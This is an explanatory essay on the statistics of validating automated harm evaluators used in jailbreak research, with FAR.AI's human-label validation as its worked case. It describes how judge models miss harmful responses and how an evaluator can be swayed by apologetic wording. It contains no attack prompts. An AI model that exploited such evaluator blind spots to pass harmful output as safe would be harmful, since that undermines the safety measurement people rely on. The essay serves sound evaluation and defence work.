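# How much a few disagreements with human raters can show about an automated harm evaluator

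## What is compared when an automated harm evaluator is checked against human raters?

An automated harm evaluator is software that takes a response written by an AI system, usually together with the request that prompted it, and labels the response harmful or not harmful. Researchers use evaluators to measure how often a model gives dangerous help, for instance under a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. Nobody reads most of these responses, so the measurement can be no better than the evaluator. To check the evaluator, researchers have humans judge a few hundred of the same responses and look at where the verdicts differ. Claims about where an evaluator fails are based on these disagreements, which are usually few.

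Human judgement is still the standard, but it does not scale to the number of responses that need judging. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) described human evaluation as costly and too slow to use during model development. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), working for the industry consortium MLCommons, sent 264 prompts to eight AI systems, first unaltered and then rewritten by a set of jailbreak attacks (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The unaltered prompts alone produced 2,112 responses, but the human-labelled set that the team used to calibrate its evaluator contained 859.

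*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares several designs of evaluator. The earliest searched the opening of a response for a stock refusal phrase and counted the attack as a success if there was none. This method takes little computation and always gives the same result, but a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing of use. Other researchers borrowed toxicity classifiers, which detect offensive language but can miss a dangerous answer written in neutral prose. Newer evaluators are either classifiers trained for the task or general language models prompted to act as judge, sometimes with a rubric that breaks the judgement into parts. Some evaluators return a yes-or-no verdict, while others return a score between 0 and 1 that is converted to a verdict using a threshold. Only the verdict is compared with the human raters' judgements.

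Human raters need to use the same definition of harm as the evaluator. Otherwise, the two will disagree even where each has applied its own definition correctly. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts a response as harmful only when it supplies usable information that materially assists the harmful request. An author labelled all 624 responses in the validation set without access to the automated labels. This matters because a rater who knows the evaluator's label may drift towards it.

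Human labels can also be wrong, so Mu speaks of an evaluator's *agreement* with humans and avoids the word "correctness". The usual error terms need the same caution, because a "false positive" is false only according to the human label.

### Two kinds of disagreement, two denominators

In an invented example, human raters label 200 responses, 20 as harmful and 180 as not harmful. A team then runs its evaluator on the same responses and finds that it disagrees with the raters on six.

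| | Humans: harmful | Humans: not harmful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Evaluator: harmful** | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| **Evaluator: not harmful** | 5 | 179 | 184 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The top row includes one *false positive*, a response that the evaluator flagged but humans labelled not harmful. The five responses under "harmful" in the row below are *misses*, or false negatives, which humans labelled harmful but the evaluator did not flag. The verdicts match on the other 194 of the 200 responses, so agreement is 97%.

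That number sounds excellent, but the evaluator has a serious weakness: it missed five of the 20 responses that humans labelled harmful. Its *miss rate*, the misses divided by all the responses that humans labelled harmful, is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Its *false-positive rate*, the false positives divided by all the responses that humans labelled not harmful, is 1 out of 180, or about 0.6%. Neither rate is calculated over all 200 responses. Someone who divides the five misses by 200 gets 2.5%, a tenth of the real miss rate, and may believe that the evaluator catches nearly every harmful response.

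Agreement is so high here because nine in ten responses are harmless, and the evaluator rarely errs on those. An evaluator that never flagged anything would agree with the humans on 180 of the 200 responses, or 90%, while missing every harmful one. If the set instead had 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the same evaluator, with the same error rates on harmful and harmless responses, would agree with the humans on about 87%.

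Published validations show the same thing. The evaluator in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, compared with 97% for the invented evaluator. But it missed 13 of the 112 responses that humans had labelled unsafe, a miss rate of 11.6%, which is less than half the invented evaluator's. Its only other disagreement was one false positive among the 88 safe responses. The team had chosen the responses so that the evaluator's verdicts split evenly between safe and unsafe, which affects how far the miss rate applies to other responses.

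Mu found a case closer to the invented one. One of six evaluators, the judge prompt from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, agreed with humans on 85.5% of 330 responses. Humans had labelled only 73 of those responses as successful jailbreaks. Mu's published scores imply that the evaluator missed 18 of the 73, again about a quarter, and wrongly flagged 30 of the other 257. An evaluator that never flagged anything would have agreed with humans on 78% of the responses.

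A good validation report therefore gives the number of false positives and the number of misses, each with its denominator. *When Do Model Internals Help?* reports 6 false positives among 258 safe responses and 3 misses among 366 harmful ones.

Which error is worse depends on what the evaluator is used for. Mu pays particular attention to false positives because, in jailbreak research, each one counts a failed attack as a success and inflates the attack's reported strength. Maple and colleagues instead tuned their evaluator to reduce misses, since passing a harmful response as safe is the more dangerous mistake. As a result, it flagged 37.9% of the safe responses, while missing 16.4% of the hazardous ones. A single agreement figure would have hidden the difference between these two error rates.

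### A published case: FAR.AI's validation

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, provides a real example with three times as many responses as the invented one and far more disagreements. It compares how well the safeguards of leading models withstand jailbreaks. The researchers had far too many responses to read, so they relied on an automated evaluator, which they validated against human labels.

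The evaluator combines three scores, each between 0 and 1, all of which come from the language model GPT-5.4-mini:

- *Compliance* measures how fully the response carries out the harmful request, and has to reach 0.75.
- *Relevance* measures how directly the response addresses the attacker's actual goal, and also has to reach 0.75.
- *Rubric fulfilment* is the share of harmful content elements, from a list drawn up for each request, that the response contains. Here 0.5 is enough, because the lists are deliberately broad and a response can do harm without covering everything on them.

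The evaluator flags a response only if it passes all three tests. Each added test can remove flags but never add them, so combining the tests keeps false positives down but allows more misses. A response that humans would call harmful goes unflagged if even one score is slightly too low.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, labelled 600 responses. The responses came from four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3) and covered five harm domains: biological, chemical, cyber, explosives, and radiological or nuclear. The labellers marked a response as harmful only if it gave specific, actionable help towards the attacker's original goal. Working instructions for some other harmful task did not count. The results of the first comparison are below, with row totals and matching verdicts calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

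| | Humans: harmful | Humans: not harmful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Evaluator: harmful** | 186 | 10 | 196 |
| **Evaluator: not harmful** | 74 | 330 | 404 |
| **Total** | 260 | 340 | 600 |

The false-positive rate is 2.9% (10 of 340), the miss rate is 28.5% (74 of 260), and agreement is 86%. These figures are from before FAR.AI had people recheck the 84 disputed responses, which changed both rates somewhat.

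The miss rates are close, 28.5% in FAR.AI's data and 25% in the invented example, but agreement differs by 11 percentage points. This is mostly because 43% of FAR.AI's responses were harmful by the human label, compared with 10% in the invented example. FAR.AI's miss rate also has more evidence behind it, since it is based on 260 harmful responses rather than 20.

### Three questions people put to the disagreements

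A team that has collected disagreements between the evaluator and human raters usually wants to know how often the evaluator errs, in which harm categories, and what kind of mistake it is making. People tend to treat the same few cases as if they answered all three questions equally well.

How often the evaluator errs is the easiest question to answer, because every labelled response is evidence. Responses on which the evaluator and the human raters agree count too, because they are in the denominators of the error rates.

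Harm categories are subject classes, such as chemical or cyber, which the team fixes before anyone labels anything. Comparing the evaluator with human raters by category means splitting the table into one smaller table per category, each with its own two denominators. Agreement can really differ between categories. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared eleven language models with human raters on which of two responses was safer. On self-harm, every model agreed with the humans less than 60% of the time, while on child sexual abuse material the best reached 78%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024 and have long been superseded. The study had 2,303 pairs of responses to divide among five categories. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark that also charts disagreement by harm category, scores its evaluators on 35,508 responses. A team with six disagreements that makes the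 same kind of chart will have categories with one disagreement or none.

Unlike a category, a failure type, such as overlooking harm that follows a disclaimer, is named only after someone reads the disagreements and notices a resemblance. Often there is no count of how many responses could have set off the same mistake, so an error rate has no denominator. A single missed response can count toward the answers to all three questions. It adds one to the misses, one to the cyber errors if its subject is hacking, and one to "harm after a disclaimer" if it opens with a warning.

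Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also show how to establish a type of failure properly. They suspected that apologetic wording misleads evaluators, so they added an apology to the start of each response and asked each model whether the original or the altered copy was safer. The content was otherwise identical, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net margin of 97 percentage points, while Cohere's Command R preferred the original by 49. Reading disagreements with human raters might have suggested this bias, but it could not have measured it and might well have missed it. If most safe responses in a set happen to open with an apology, an evaluator that merely reacts to apologies will agree with the humans nearly all the time.

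### Why the count would come out differently next time

All three questions are hard to answer because the team wants to know how the evaluator performs on responses in general but has labelled only some of them. A different sample of 200 would have produced a different number of misses, even with the same evaluator and equally careful raters. Statisticians call this *sampling error*, which doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

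Suppose that in the invented example the evaluator's true miss rate, the one that endless labelling would give, is 25%, and that the team draws 20 harmful responses independently. The team will then count exactly five misses only about one time in five. In about four draws out of five, it will count between three and seven misses and so report a miss rate between 15% and 35%. In the remaining draws, the reported rate will fall outside that range.

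The team, by contrast, sees only the count and has to estimate the true miss rate. Five misses out of 20 fit a true rate of 25% best, but an evaluator with a true rate of 15% would produce exactly five about 10% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would do so about 7% of the time. The team can't tell these evaluators apart from the count alone, although most people would deploy the one with a 15% miss rate much more confidently than the one with a 40% miss rate.

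A *confidence interval* quantifies this doubt as a range of values for the true rate, calculated from the counts. If many teams each drew a fresh sample and calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% describes the method over repeated use, so any particular interval may still miss the true rate.

For the initial FAR.AI counts, Timm and colleagues give 95% intervals of 23.3% to 34.2% for the miss rate of 28.5%, and 1.6% to 5.3% for the false-positive rate of 2.9%. They used the Wilson formula, which works well when counts are small. Even with 260 harmful responses, the miss rate is uncertain by about five points either way. The invented team's interval is much wider because only 20 of its 200 validation responses are harmful, and the miss rate is calculated from those 20 alone.

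The interval accounts only for chance variation in which responses were sampled. If the raters mislabelled some responses, or the team picked responses that differ from those the evaluator will score in use, the estimate and the interval both shift, but the interval does not widen to reflect the error.

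## How precisely does a handful of disagreements fix an error rate?

The invented team counted five misses among 20 harmful responses, a result that an evaluator with a true miss rate of 15% or 40% could also have produced. To turn that doubt into a range, statisticians start from a model of how the count arises. In the *binomial model*, the evaluator errs on each response with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of exactly k errors in n responses is then

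C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n responses are the errors. For five misses in 20 there are 15,504 ways, and with p = 25% the formula gives 20%.

Here n is the denominator of the rate, which is 20 for misses, 180 for false positives and 200 for all disagreements. Responses that share a prompt or an attack are not independent, and intervals calculated as if they were are too narrow. In the game experiments of *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), such intervals were too narrow by a median factor of 4.1.

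Over many samples, the observed rate k/n, usually written p̂, averages p. Its standard deviation, roughly how far it typically is from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true miss rate of 25% and 20 harmful responses, the standard deviation is 9.7 percentage points.

### The textbook interval

When n is large, the observed rates from repeated samples follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around p, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of it. This is an application of the central limit theorem. The team doesn't know p, so it cannot calculate the standard deviation, but it can put the observed rate in its place. The result is the normal-approximation interval, also known as the Wald interval:

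p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For the six disagreements among 200 responses, p̂ is 3% and its standard error (its estimated standard deviation) is 1.2 points, so the interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%. Most introductory textbooks teach this method, and it is common in AI evaluation too. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.

Substituting p̂ for p makes the interval unreliable when there are few errors. One false positive among 180 harmless responses gives an interval from −0.5% to 1.6%, but an error rate can't be negative. The lower limit falls below zero whenever a team finds one, two or three errors in 14 or more responses. If the team finds no errors, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. An evaluator that missed none of 20 harmful responses would therefore be assigned a miss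 rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty, even though it could still miss others.

Readers can at least see that something is wrong with these absurd intervals. A more serious problem is that the interval contains the true rate less often than the stated 95% of the time, even when it looks reasonable. Statisticians call the actual percentage the interval's *coverage*. Suppose the true miss rate is 10% and many teams each label 20 harmful responses. About 12% of the teams will find no misses and report an interval of zero width, which excludes the true rate, so coverage is only about 88%. According to *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), coverage for samples of 20 averages 85.1% across all possible true rates, and it falls almost to zero when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%.

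Coverage does not improve steadily as samples get larger. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage was 94.5% with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all samples. The upper limit for these samples is 0.5006% with 591 observations, just above the true rate, but 0.4997% with 592, so their intervals no longer contain the true rate.

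Brown and colleagues found that the usual textbook advice on when to use the normal interval is unreliable. Textbooks usually say to avoid it unless the expected numbers of errors and of correct verdicts are both at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 observations and a true error rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, yet coverage is only 91.9%. The condition is also impossible to check, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown true rate.

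### The Wilson interval

The statistician Edwin Wilson avoided the substitution in 1927. His interval contains every candidate value of p that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate, where the standard deviation is the one that this p would produce:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

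[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For five misses in 20, p̂ is 0.25, z²/2n is 0.096 and z²/n is 0.192. The square-root term is 0.1085, and multiplying it by z gives 0.2127. The limits are therefore (0.346 − 0.2127)/1.192 and (0.346 + 0.2127)/1.192, or 11.2% and 46.9%.

The interval is lopsided because a true miss rate near 50% produces more scatter than one near zero. If the true rate were 11.2%, the lower limit, the standard deviation would be 7.0 points, and the observed 25% would be 1.96 standard deviations above it. If the true rate were 46.9%, the upper limit, the standard deviation would be 11.2 points, and 25% would be 1.96 standard deviations below it. A true rate well above the observed one is therefore easier to reconcile with the data than one equally far below.

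For five errors in 20 verdicts, the middle of the Wilson interval is 29%, higher than the observed rate of 25%. It is the rate the team would have observed with about 1.92 extra errors and 1.92 extra correct verdicts. The statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull turned this into a shortcut, which adds two of each and then uses the textbook formula. Here the shortcut gives 11.0% to 47.4%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

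The normal interval for the same data is 6.0% to 44.0%. It is slightly wider than Wilson's, although normal intervals are too narrow near zero, but both its limits are too low. A team that used it would treat a miss rate of 7% as compatible with its data and one of 46% as incompatible, whereas Wilson's interval excludes 7% and includes 46%.

Wilson's interval has its own weakness at true rates very close to zero. For one error in n responses, its lower limit is about 0.18/n. If the true rate is slightly below that, the interval excludes the true rate whenever the sample contains an error. About 84% of samples contain no errors, so coverage is about 84%, as Brown and colleagues showed. In the invented example, this affects the lower limit for the false-positive rate, 0.1%, which the correction proposed by Brown and colleagues would reduce to 0.03%. The upper limit, which is the one to use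 when deciding whether an evaluator raises too many false alarms, stays at 3.1%.

### Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. For five misses in 20, its lower limit is 8.7%, the true rate at which five or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is 49.1%, the rate at which five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage is usually above 95%, and the interval is wider than exact 95% coverage would require.

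A Bayesian interval starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each error rate was before anyone saw the data. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k errors in n responses, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% *credible interval*, which for five errors in 20 responses is 11.3% to 47.2%.

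The four methods give these results for the invented example, along with a hypothetical case in which the evaluator missed none of the 20 harmful responses:

| Errors observed | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 disagreements in 200 | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 1.1% to 6.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 5 misses in 20 | 6.0% to 44.0% | 11.2% to 46.9% | 8.7% to 49.1% | 11.3% to 47.2% |
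| 1 false positive in 180 | −0.5% to 1.6% | 0.1% to 3.1% | 0.01% to 3.1% | 0.1% to 3.0% |
| 0 misses in 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

Statisticians disagree about whether the Clopper-Pearson guarantee is worth the extra width. Brown and colleagues called the interval "wastefully conservative". For samples of up to 40, they recommended Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior, the Jeffreys prior. For larger samples they preferred the Agresti-Coull interval because it is simple and performs about as well. In a comment published with the paper, Agresti and Coull said they would use Wilson's interval in practice and keep their own for teaching.

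George Casella, another commentator, objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta agreed, arguing that an interval that is right more often than stated is better than one that is right less often. They pointed to newer methods that still guarantee the stated coverage but give shorter intervals than Clopper-Pearson. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so 95% should mean "close to 95%", and that the guaranteed intervals could still be 8% to 10% longer than theirs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the choice among the alternatives to the normal interval largely to taste. It reports that Wilson coverage is usually within 2.5 points of 95% and that the Clopper-Pearson interval is only modestly wider.

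The choice between the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals should depend on what happens if the interval is wrong. Suppose a developer will reject any evaluator whose miss rate is shown to exceed 10%. For five misses in 20, the Wilson interval excludes 10%, but the Clopper-Pearson interval includes it. This is because an evaluator with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would miss five or more in 20 about 4.3% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% that Clopper-Pearson allows in each tail. If the decision depends on which accepted method the team uses, the team needs more data. Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice when a team has to certify that an error rate stays below a limit and a wrong assurance would have serious consequences. For routine reporting, the Wilson interval is closer to what readers expect 95% to mean.

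A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the error rate exceeds a particular value, which a confidence interval does not provide. With a uniform prior and five misses in 20, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 15% is about 92%, and the probability that it exceeds 40% is about 10%. But these figures depend on the prior, and strongly so with only 20 responses. A team that expected a miss rate of around 10% might choose a prior worth two misses in 20 earlier responses. Its average estimate after the data would be 17.5%, compared with 27% under the uniform prior. With FAR.AI's 74 misses among 260 harmful responses, the estimates would be much closer, at 27.1% and 28.6% respectively. In a small validation, a reader who does not share the team's prior therefore has little reason to accept its result.

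### No errors observed

An evaluator that makes no mistakes on its validation set may still make them elsewhere. To find out how high its error rate could plausibly be, suppose the true rate is p. Each response escapes error with probability 1 − p, so n independent responses all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

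(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n responses without an error, the 95% upper limit p on the error rate is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*.

If the invented evaluator had caught all 20 harmful responses, the rule would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 15%, while solving the equation exactly gives 13.9%. The rule slightly overstates the limit when n is small, but by 180 responses the two nearly agree, at 1.67% and 1.65%. For the miss rate, n is still the 20 harmful responses, not all 200.

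The table's upper limits for zero misses in 20 are higher, at 16% to 17%, because those intervals are two-sided and allow only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the equation gives the Clopper-Pearson limit, about 3.7/n. Either convention is defensible as long as it is stated in the report.

Researchers often get zero counts. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) recorded how often language models showed certain protective behaviours. It had only 30 responses for each combination of model and condition, and several behaviours never appeared. For those cases it gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 11.4%. A behaviour that a model shows one time in 20 would be missing from all 30 responses about 21% of the time.

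### Testing the methods on simulated evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued that AI researchers should stop using normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for small evaluations. They were writing about benchmarks, where a model answers each question correctly or incorrectly, but the same statistics apply when an evaluator agrees or disagrees with a human label.

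Coverage can be measured only when the true accuracy is known, so the researchers simulated the data. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. They then calculated intervals with each method at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. They repeated the whole simulation five times with different random seeds.

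The normal intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should have at every dataset size, and the shortfall was worst on the smallest datasets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also had coverage that was too low. It can't help when a sample contains no errors, because every resample will contain none either. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small datasets, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single error rate, and note that standard Python software calculates both. For data with related questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the relationships had the right coverage at all sizes.

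The simulation favours the Bayesian method in one respect, because the researchers drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution and then used a uniform prior in the analysis. When the prior matches the distribution of the true accuracies, Bayesian intervals have the correct average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues checked the effect of this match by also drawing accuracies from distributions concentrated around 50% or towards the high or low end. The Bayesian intervals then became too wide on small datasets, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of normal intervals. Wilson's interval uses no prior, so its good result does not depend on such a match.

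The simulations also understate how often the normal interval fails for harm evaluators, because they draw rates evenly from 0% to 100%, while harm evaluators' false-positive rates are often a few percent or less. With a true rate of 1% and 100 harmless responses, 37% of samples contain no false positives, and the normal interval misses the true rate in all of them. Its coverage is about 63%, compared with an average of 92.5% in the simulations. Wilson's interval covers the true rate about 92% of the time in the same case.

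Bowyer and colleagues concede that normal intervals are usually adequate when there is plenty of independent data. They give no minimum sample size, because it depends on the case, and argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and work as well on large samples. There seems to be no published rebuttal of the paper, and later tests support its advice on single rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for small AI evaluations, found that Wilson and Jeffreys intervals performed best on simulated yes-or-no data. It recommends Wilson intervals for samples of 10 to 100.

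### Why the number of errors matters more than the number of responses

Even a better formula gives a wide interval when the count is small. For six disagreements in 200 responses, the Wilson interval is 1.4% to 6.4%, so the highest plausible rate is more than four times the lowest. If the team had labelled 2,000 responses and found 60 disagreements, the observed rate would still be 3%, but the interval would be 2.3% to 3.8%.

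When errors are rare, the relative uncertainty in the error rate depends almost entirely on how many errors the team has seen. The standard deviation of the count is roughly its square root, which is about 41% of the count for six errors and 13% for 60. For an error rate of 3%, a margin of two or three percentage points is nearly as large as the rate itself. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) therefore argues for judging the margin of error relative to the rate.

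FAR.AI's validation shows the same effect in a much larger set. For its 74 misses among 260 harmful responses, the normal interval would be 23.0% to 33.9%, nearly identical to the published Wilson interval of 23.3% to 34.2%. For its 10 false positives among 340 harmless responses, the normal interval would be 1.1% to 4.7%, while the Wilson interval is 1.6% to 5.3%. The choice of method affects the false-positive rate more, despite its larger denominator, because that rate is based on only 10 errors.

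## How many of the disagreements are mistakes by the humans?

A confidence interval for a miss rate is calculated as if every human label were correct. But raters who read hundreds of long, technical responses sometimes overlook a paragraph or apply the instructions loosely, and most of these mistakes count against the evaluator as disagreements.

Suppose the evaluator and the raters each give the wrong verdict on 3% of responses, independently. With only two possible labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The evaluator alone is wrong on 0.03 × 0.97, or 2.91%, of responses, and the raters alone are wrong on another 2.91%. In 200 responses, that makes about 12 disagreements on average, twice as many as in the invented example, and about six of them are the humans' mistakes. Both are wrong on a further 0.09% of responses, but these errors don't show up as disagreements because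 the two verdicts match.

The share of disagreements that are human mistakes depends on how often the raters err compared with the evaluator. If the raters err on 1% of responses and the evaluator on 3%, about a quarter of the disagreements are human mistakes. If the rates are reversed, about three quarters are. When a team keeps improving its evaluator but not its labels, rater mistakes make up a growing share of the remaining disagreements.

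When most responses are harmless, rater mistakes distort the evaluator's apparent miss rate far more than its apparent false-positive rate. Suppose a perfect evaluator judges 200 responses, 20 of them harmful, and the raters mislabel 3% of the harmful responses and 3% of the harmless ones. The raters will label about 5.4 of the 180 harmless responses harmful, and the evaluator will appear to have missed these because it correctly doesn't flag them. Since the raters label about 24.8 responses harmful in total, the evaluator's apparent miss rate will be 22%, while its apparent false-positive rate will be only 0.3%. The five misses in the invented example could all be rater mistakes of this kind.

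Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derived the general formula for medical tests. In the terms used here, if the evaluator and the humans err independently,

apparent miss rate = true miss rate + (1 − s) × f × J / H

where s is the share of responses that are really harmful, f is the share of harmless responses that humans call harmful, H is the share of all responses that humans call harmful, and J is 1 minus the evaluator's true miss rate and true false-positive rate. For the perfect evaluator, J is 1 and the added term is 0.9 × 0.03 / 0.124, which gives the 22%. If 43% of the responses were harmful, as in FAR.AI's set, the same 3% of slips would add only about 4 points.

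It is a strong assumption that the evaluator and the rater make mistakes independently. A rater without chemistry training and the evaluator may both overlook the same dangerous detail in a technical answer. Shared mistakes look like agreement and lower the apparent miss rate, whereas random slips raise it. Subtil and colleagues add a term for shared mistakes, but nobody can calculate it without knowing which answers are actually harmful.

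### Slips and differences of judgement

A slip is a label that the rater would change after a second careful reading. On other responses, careful raters apply the same instructions and still disagree. For example, under FAR.AI's instructions, a procedure without exact numbers counts as harmful if its steps give non-obvious help towards the attacker's goal, but not if it is a generic outline that anyone could write. Sensible people can disagree about which of these descriptions fits a response.

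Specialists also disagree with each other. Timm and colleagues had two outside experts rate each request in one of their two datasets for viability and potential harm. The experts largely agreed on biological, cyber, and radiological and nuclear requests. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have educational or industrial uses. The experts were rating requests, but anyone judging a response on these subjects faces the same ambiguity.

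FAR.AI also measured how often its own labellers differed. Each of the 600 responses had one main label, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.80. If both raters called 43% of the responses harmful, they must have differed on about 12 of the 120, or 10%. The evaluator differed from the main labels on 14% of the full set, only somewhat more often than a second human did.

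Raters can remove slips by reading more carefully, but differences of judgement need clearer instructions or a record of the split. FAR.AI's five labellers began with 10 shared examples, discussed where they differed and refined the instructions. Where raters remain divided, a team can calculate the error rates both ways. If they stay split on two of the invented evaluator's five misses, the miss rate is 25% (5 of 20) with both responses counted as harmful and 17% (3 of 18) with both counted as harmless. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives a similar pair of calculations as one option when a medical test itself returns an unclear result.

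### FAR.AI's second look at its 84 disagreements

After the first comparison, FAR.AI had reviewers relabel all 84 disputed responses. The reviewers saw only the request and the response, not the evaluator's verdict or the first label. They judged 16 of the 74 misses to be harmless and 2 of the 10 false positives to be harmful, so they agreed with the evaluator in 18 of the 84 disputes, or 21%.

These changes affect the denominators as well as the error counts. The 16 overturned misses now count as harmless responses, and the two overturned false positives now count as harmful ones. The miss rate fell from 28.5% (74 of 260) to 23.6% (58 of 246), and the false-positive rate fell from 2.9% (10 of 340) to 2.3% (8 of 354). The 95% interval for the miss rate is now 18.7% to 29.3%.

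The share of misses that the reviewers overturned varied widely by model: 3 of 40 for Grok 4.3, 8 of 29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and all 5 for GPT-5.5. On the first labels, the evaluator had missed every harmful response from GPT-5.5, a miss rate of 100% with an interval from 57% to 100%. After the review, the set contained no harmful responses from GPT-5.5, so the miss rate could no longer be calculated. When a model almost never gives harmful help, a few labeling mistakes can account for all of the "harmful" labels on its responses.

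The review also changed how the harm domains compared. Under the first labels, the evaluator missed 34% of harmful responses in both the biological domain and the radiological and nuclear domain. The reviewers overturned 1 of the 21 biological misses and 8 of the 19 radiological and nuclear misses, which lowered the miss rates to 33% and 23%.

The overturned labels behind the 21% are a mixture of mistakes and differences of judgement. Each disputed response was reread once, and the new verdict replaced the old one. Many of these responses are probably borderline, so a second reader may disagree with the first only because they apply a stricter or looser standard. A third reader might have restored some of the original labels.

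The figure also comes from FAR.AI's labellers and evaluator, so other teams can't assume that it applies to theirs. A team with a small validation can't estimate its own figure precisely either. If it reviewed all six of its disagreements and overturned the human label in three, the Wilson interval for the share of human mistakes would run from 19% to 81%.

### Why reviewing only disagreements can never raise the error rates

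Let M be the number of misses and T the number of harmful responses that the evaluator caught, both according to the first labels. The miss rate is M/(T + M). If a review overturns a of the misses and b of the false positives, it becomes

(M − a) / (T + b + M − a)

Overturning the first rater's label on a miss removes an error. When the overturned label is on a false positive, the response becomes a harmful one that the evaluator caught. Both changes lower the miss rate, and the same reasoning applies to the false-positive rate. No one reviews the responses on which the evaluator and the first rater agreed, so no new error can appear.

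Medical researchers call this procedure *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. They used it widely to evaluate DNA-based tests, which could detect infections missed by the reference method of growing the organism in a culture. They ran a third test on the samples where the two methods disagreed and corrected the reference accordingly, so that the new test would not be penalised for being better than the reference. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) traces the practice back to at least 1984 and the first published concerns to 1996. It shows that the procedure can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (Hadgu, 2000) endorses a hypothetical example from *Discrepant Analysis* (McAdam, 2000) in which the procedure markedly and wrongly improves a test's results.

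The FDA points out that even a coin flip in place of the third test would improve the apparent agreement. Applied to FAR.AI's 84 disputes, a fair coin would on average overturn 37 of the 74 misses and 5 of the 10 false positives:

| Labels used | Misses | False positives | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First labels | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 86% |
| After FAR.AI's blind review | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 89% |
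| After a coin toss, on average | 37 of 228 (16.2%) | 5 of 372 (1.3%) | 93% |

Coin flips are unrelated to harm, yet they would make the evaluator look better than FAR.AI's reviewers did. This does not show that the review was poor, since the reviewers read the responses and overturned far fewer labels than a coin would have. But the error rates could not have risen whoever did the reviewing, so their fall is not in itself evidence that the new labels are more accurate.

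FAR.AI did not review 516 cases where the evaluator and the labeller agreed. In 330 of these, both called the response harmless. If 17 of those 330, about 5%, were actually harmful, the miss rate would be back at 28.5%.

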